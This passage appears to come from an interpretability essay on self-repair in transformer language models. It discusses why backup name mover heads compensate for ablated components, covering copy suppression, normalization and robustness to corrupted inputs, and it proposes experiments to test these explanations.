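The simplest version of the hypothesis, in which a later head responds to the current guess itself, also fits most of these backups poorly, because McDougall and colleagues found that the direction that raises Mary's logit has little influence on them. The remaining version, in which a separate signal indicates that the name has already been copied, can be tested. Researchers could isolate the part of the name movers' output that suppresses the backups, then add only that part to the residual stream while the name movers are ablated. If this version is right, the backups should stay inactive even though no head has copied the name,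 and the same signal should work for any name.

### Compensation as a by-product

Compensation may also have no purpose of its own. Rushing and Nanda say they first assumed that models repaired themselves intentionally, but became more cautious after finding that normalization causes part of the effect. Ablation can create internal states that no input would produce. Training never shaped how the model responds to those states, so a response that offsets the damage may be an accident.

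Several of the known mechanisms need not have developed to compensate for lost components. Normalization keeps the residual stream at a manageable scale, and copy suppression may correct overconfidence or crude copying. If copy suppression is an important source of compensation, models with less of it should compensate less. The larger Pythia models that Gupta and colleagues tested do show less suppression and less compensation. A stronger test would change suppression directly, by training models of the same size on text where crude copying is more often correct.

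Real substitutes could also arise as a by-product of learning from many kinds of text. A head that learned to copy names in one kind of text may be able to copy them in another. The backup name movers, which sometimes copy names on ordinary text, would then be useful even if no other head ever failed.

This explanation predicts that every backup improves the model's predictions on some kind of text when nothing is ablated. A head that never improves the intact model's predictions, but takes over after an ablation, would be evidence that training favoured robustness for its own sake. Researchers would have to test the backups on a wide range of text to look for such a head.

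### Damage that occurs in use

Backup components might not be wasted parameters, because something similar to an ablation could happen in normal use. For example, a misspelled or missing word might prevent a head from finding what it normally attends to, and a backup could then be useful.

Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, trained small transformers without MLP layers on error-free arithmetic sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8, then tested them with some of the numbers blanked out or replaced. The larger model, with 10 layers, still gave the right answer half of the time when 40% of the positions were corrupted. Further training on sequences with half of the positions corrupted raised that tolerance from 40% to 90% of positions, with almost no loss of accuracy on clean sequences. So the model could recover from corrupted inputs without having trained on them, but such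 training made it much more robust. Dropout could similarly strengthen compensation for ablated components without being necessary for it.

The two kinds of recovery may not share a mechanism, and Garg and Beck treat them as related but distinct. On corrupted sequences, removing four, six or all eight heads in a single layer left accuracy close to its previous level, averaged over layers. Recovery therefore doesn't seem to depend on the heads of any one layer, although the average could hide a layer that matters. The sequences are also highly redundant. A model can often infer the rule from a few intact numbers, so it could recover from the corruption with every component working normally and no backup involved.

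The name task would allow a more direct test. Researchers could add typos to the sentences about Mary and John, select those where the name movers contribute less than usual, and check whether the backups contribute more. They could then freeze the backups at their outputs from the clean sentences. If the backups help compensate for the typos, freezing them should lower accuracy on those sentences. If accuracy stays the same, the model must be recovering in some other way.
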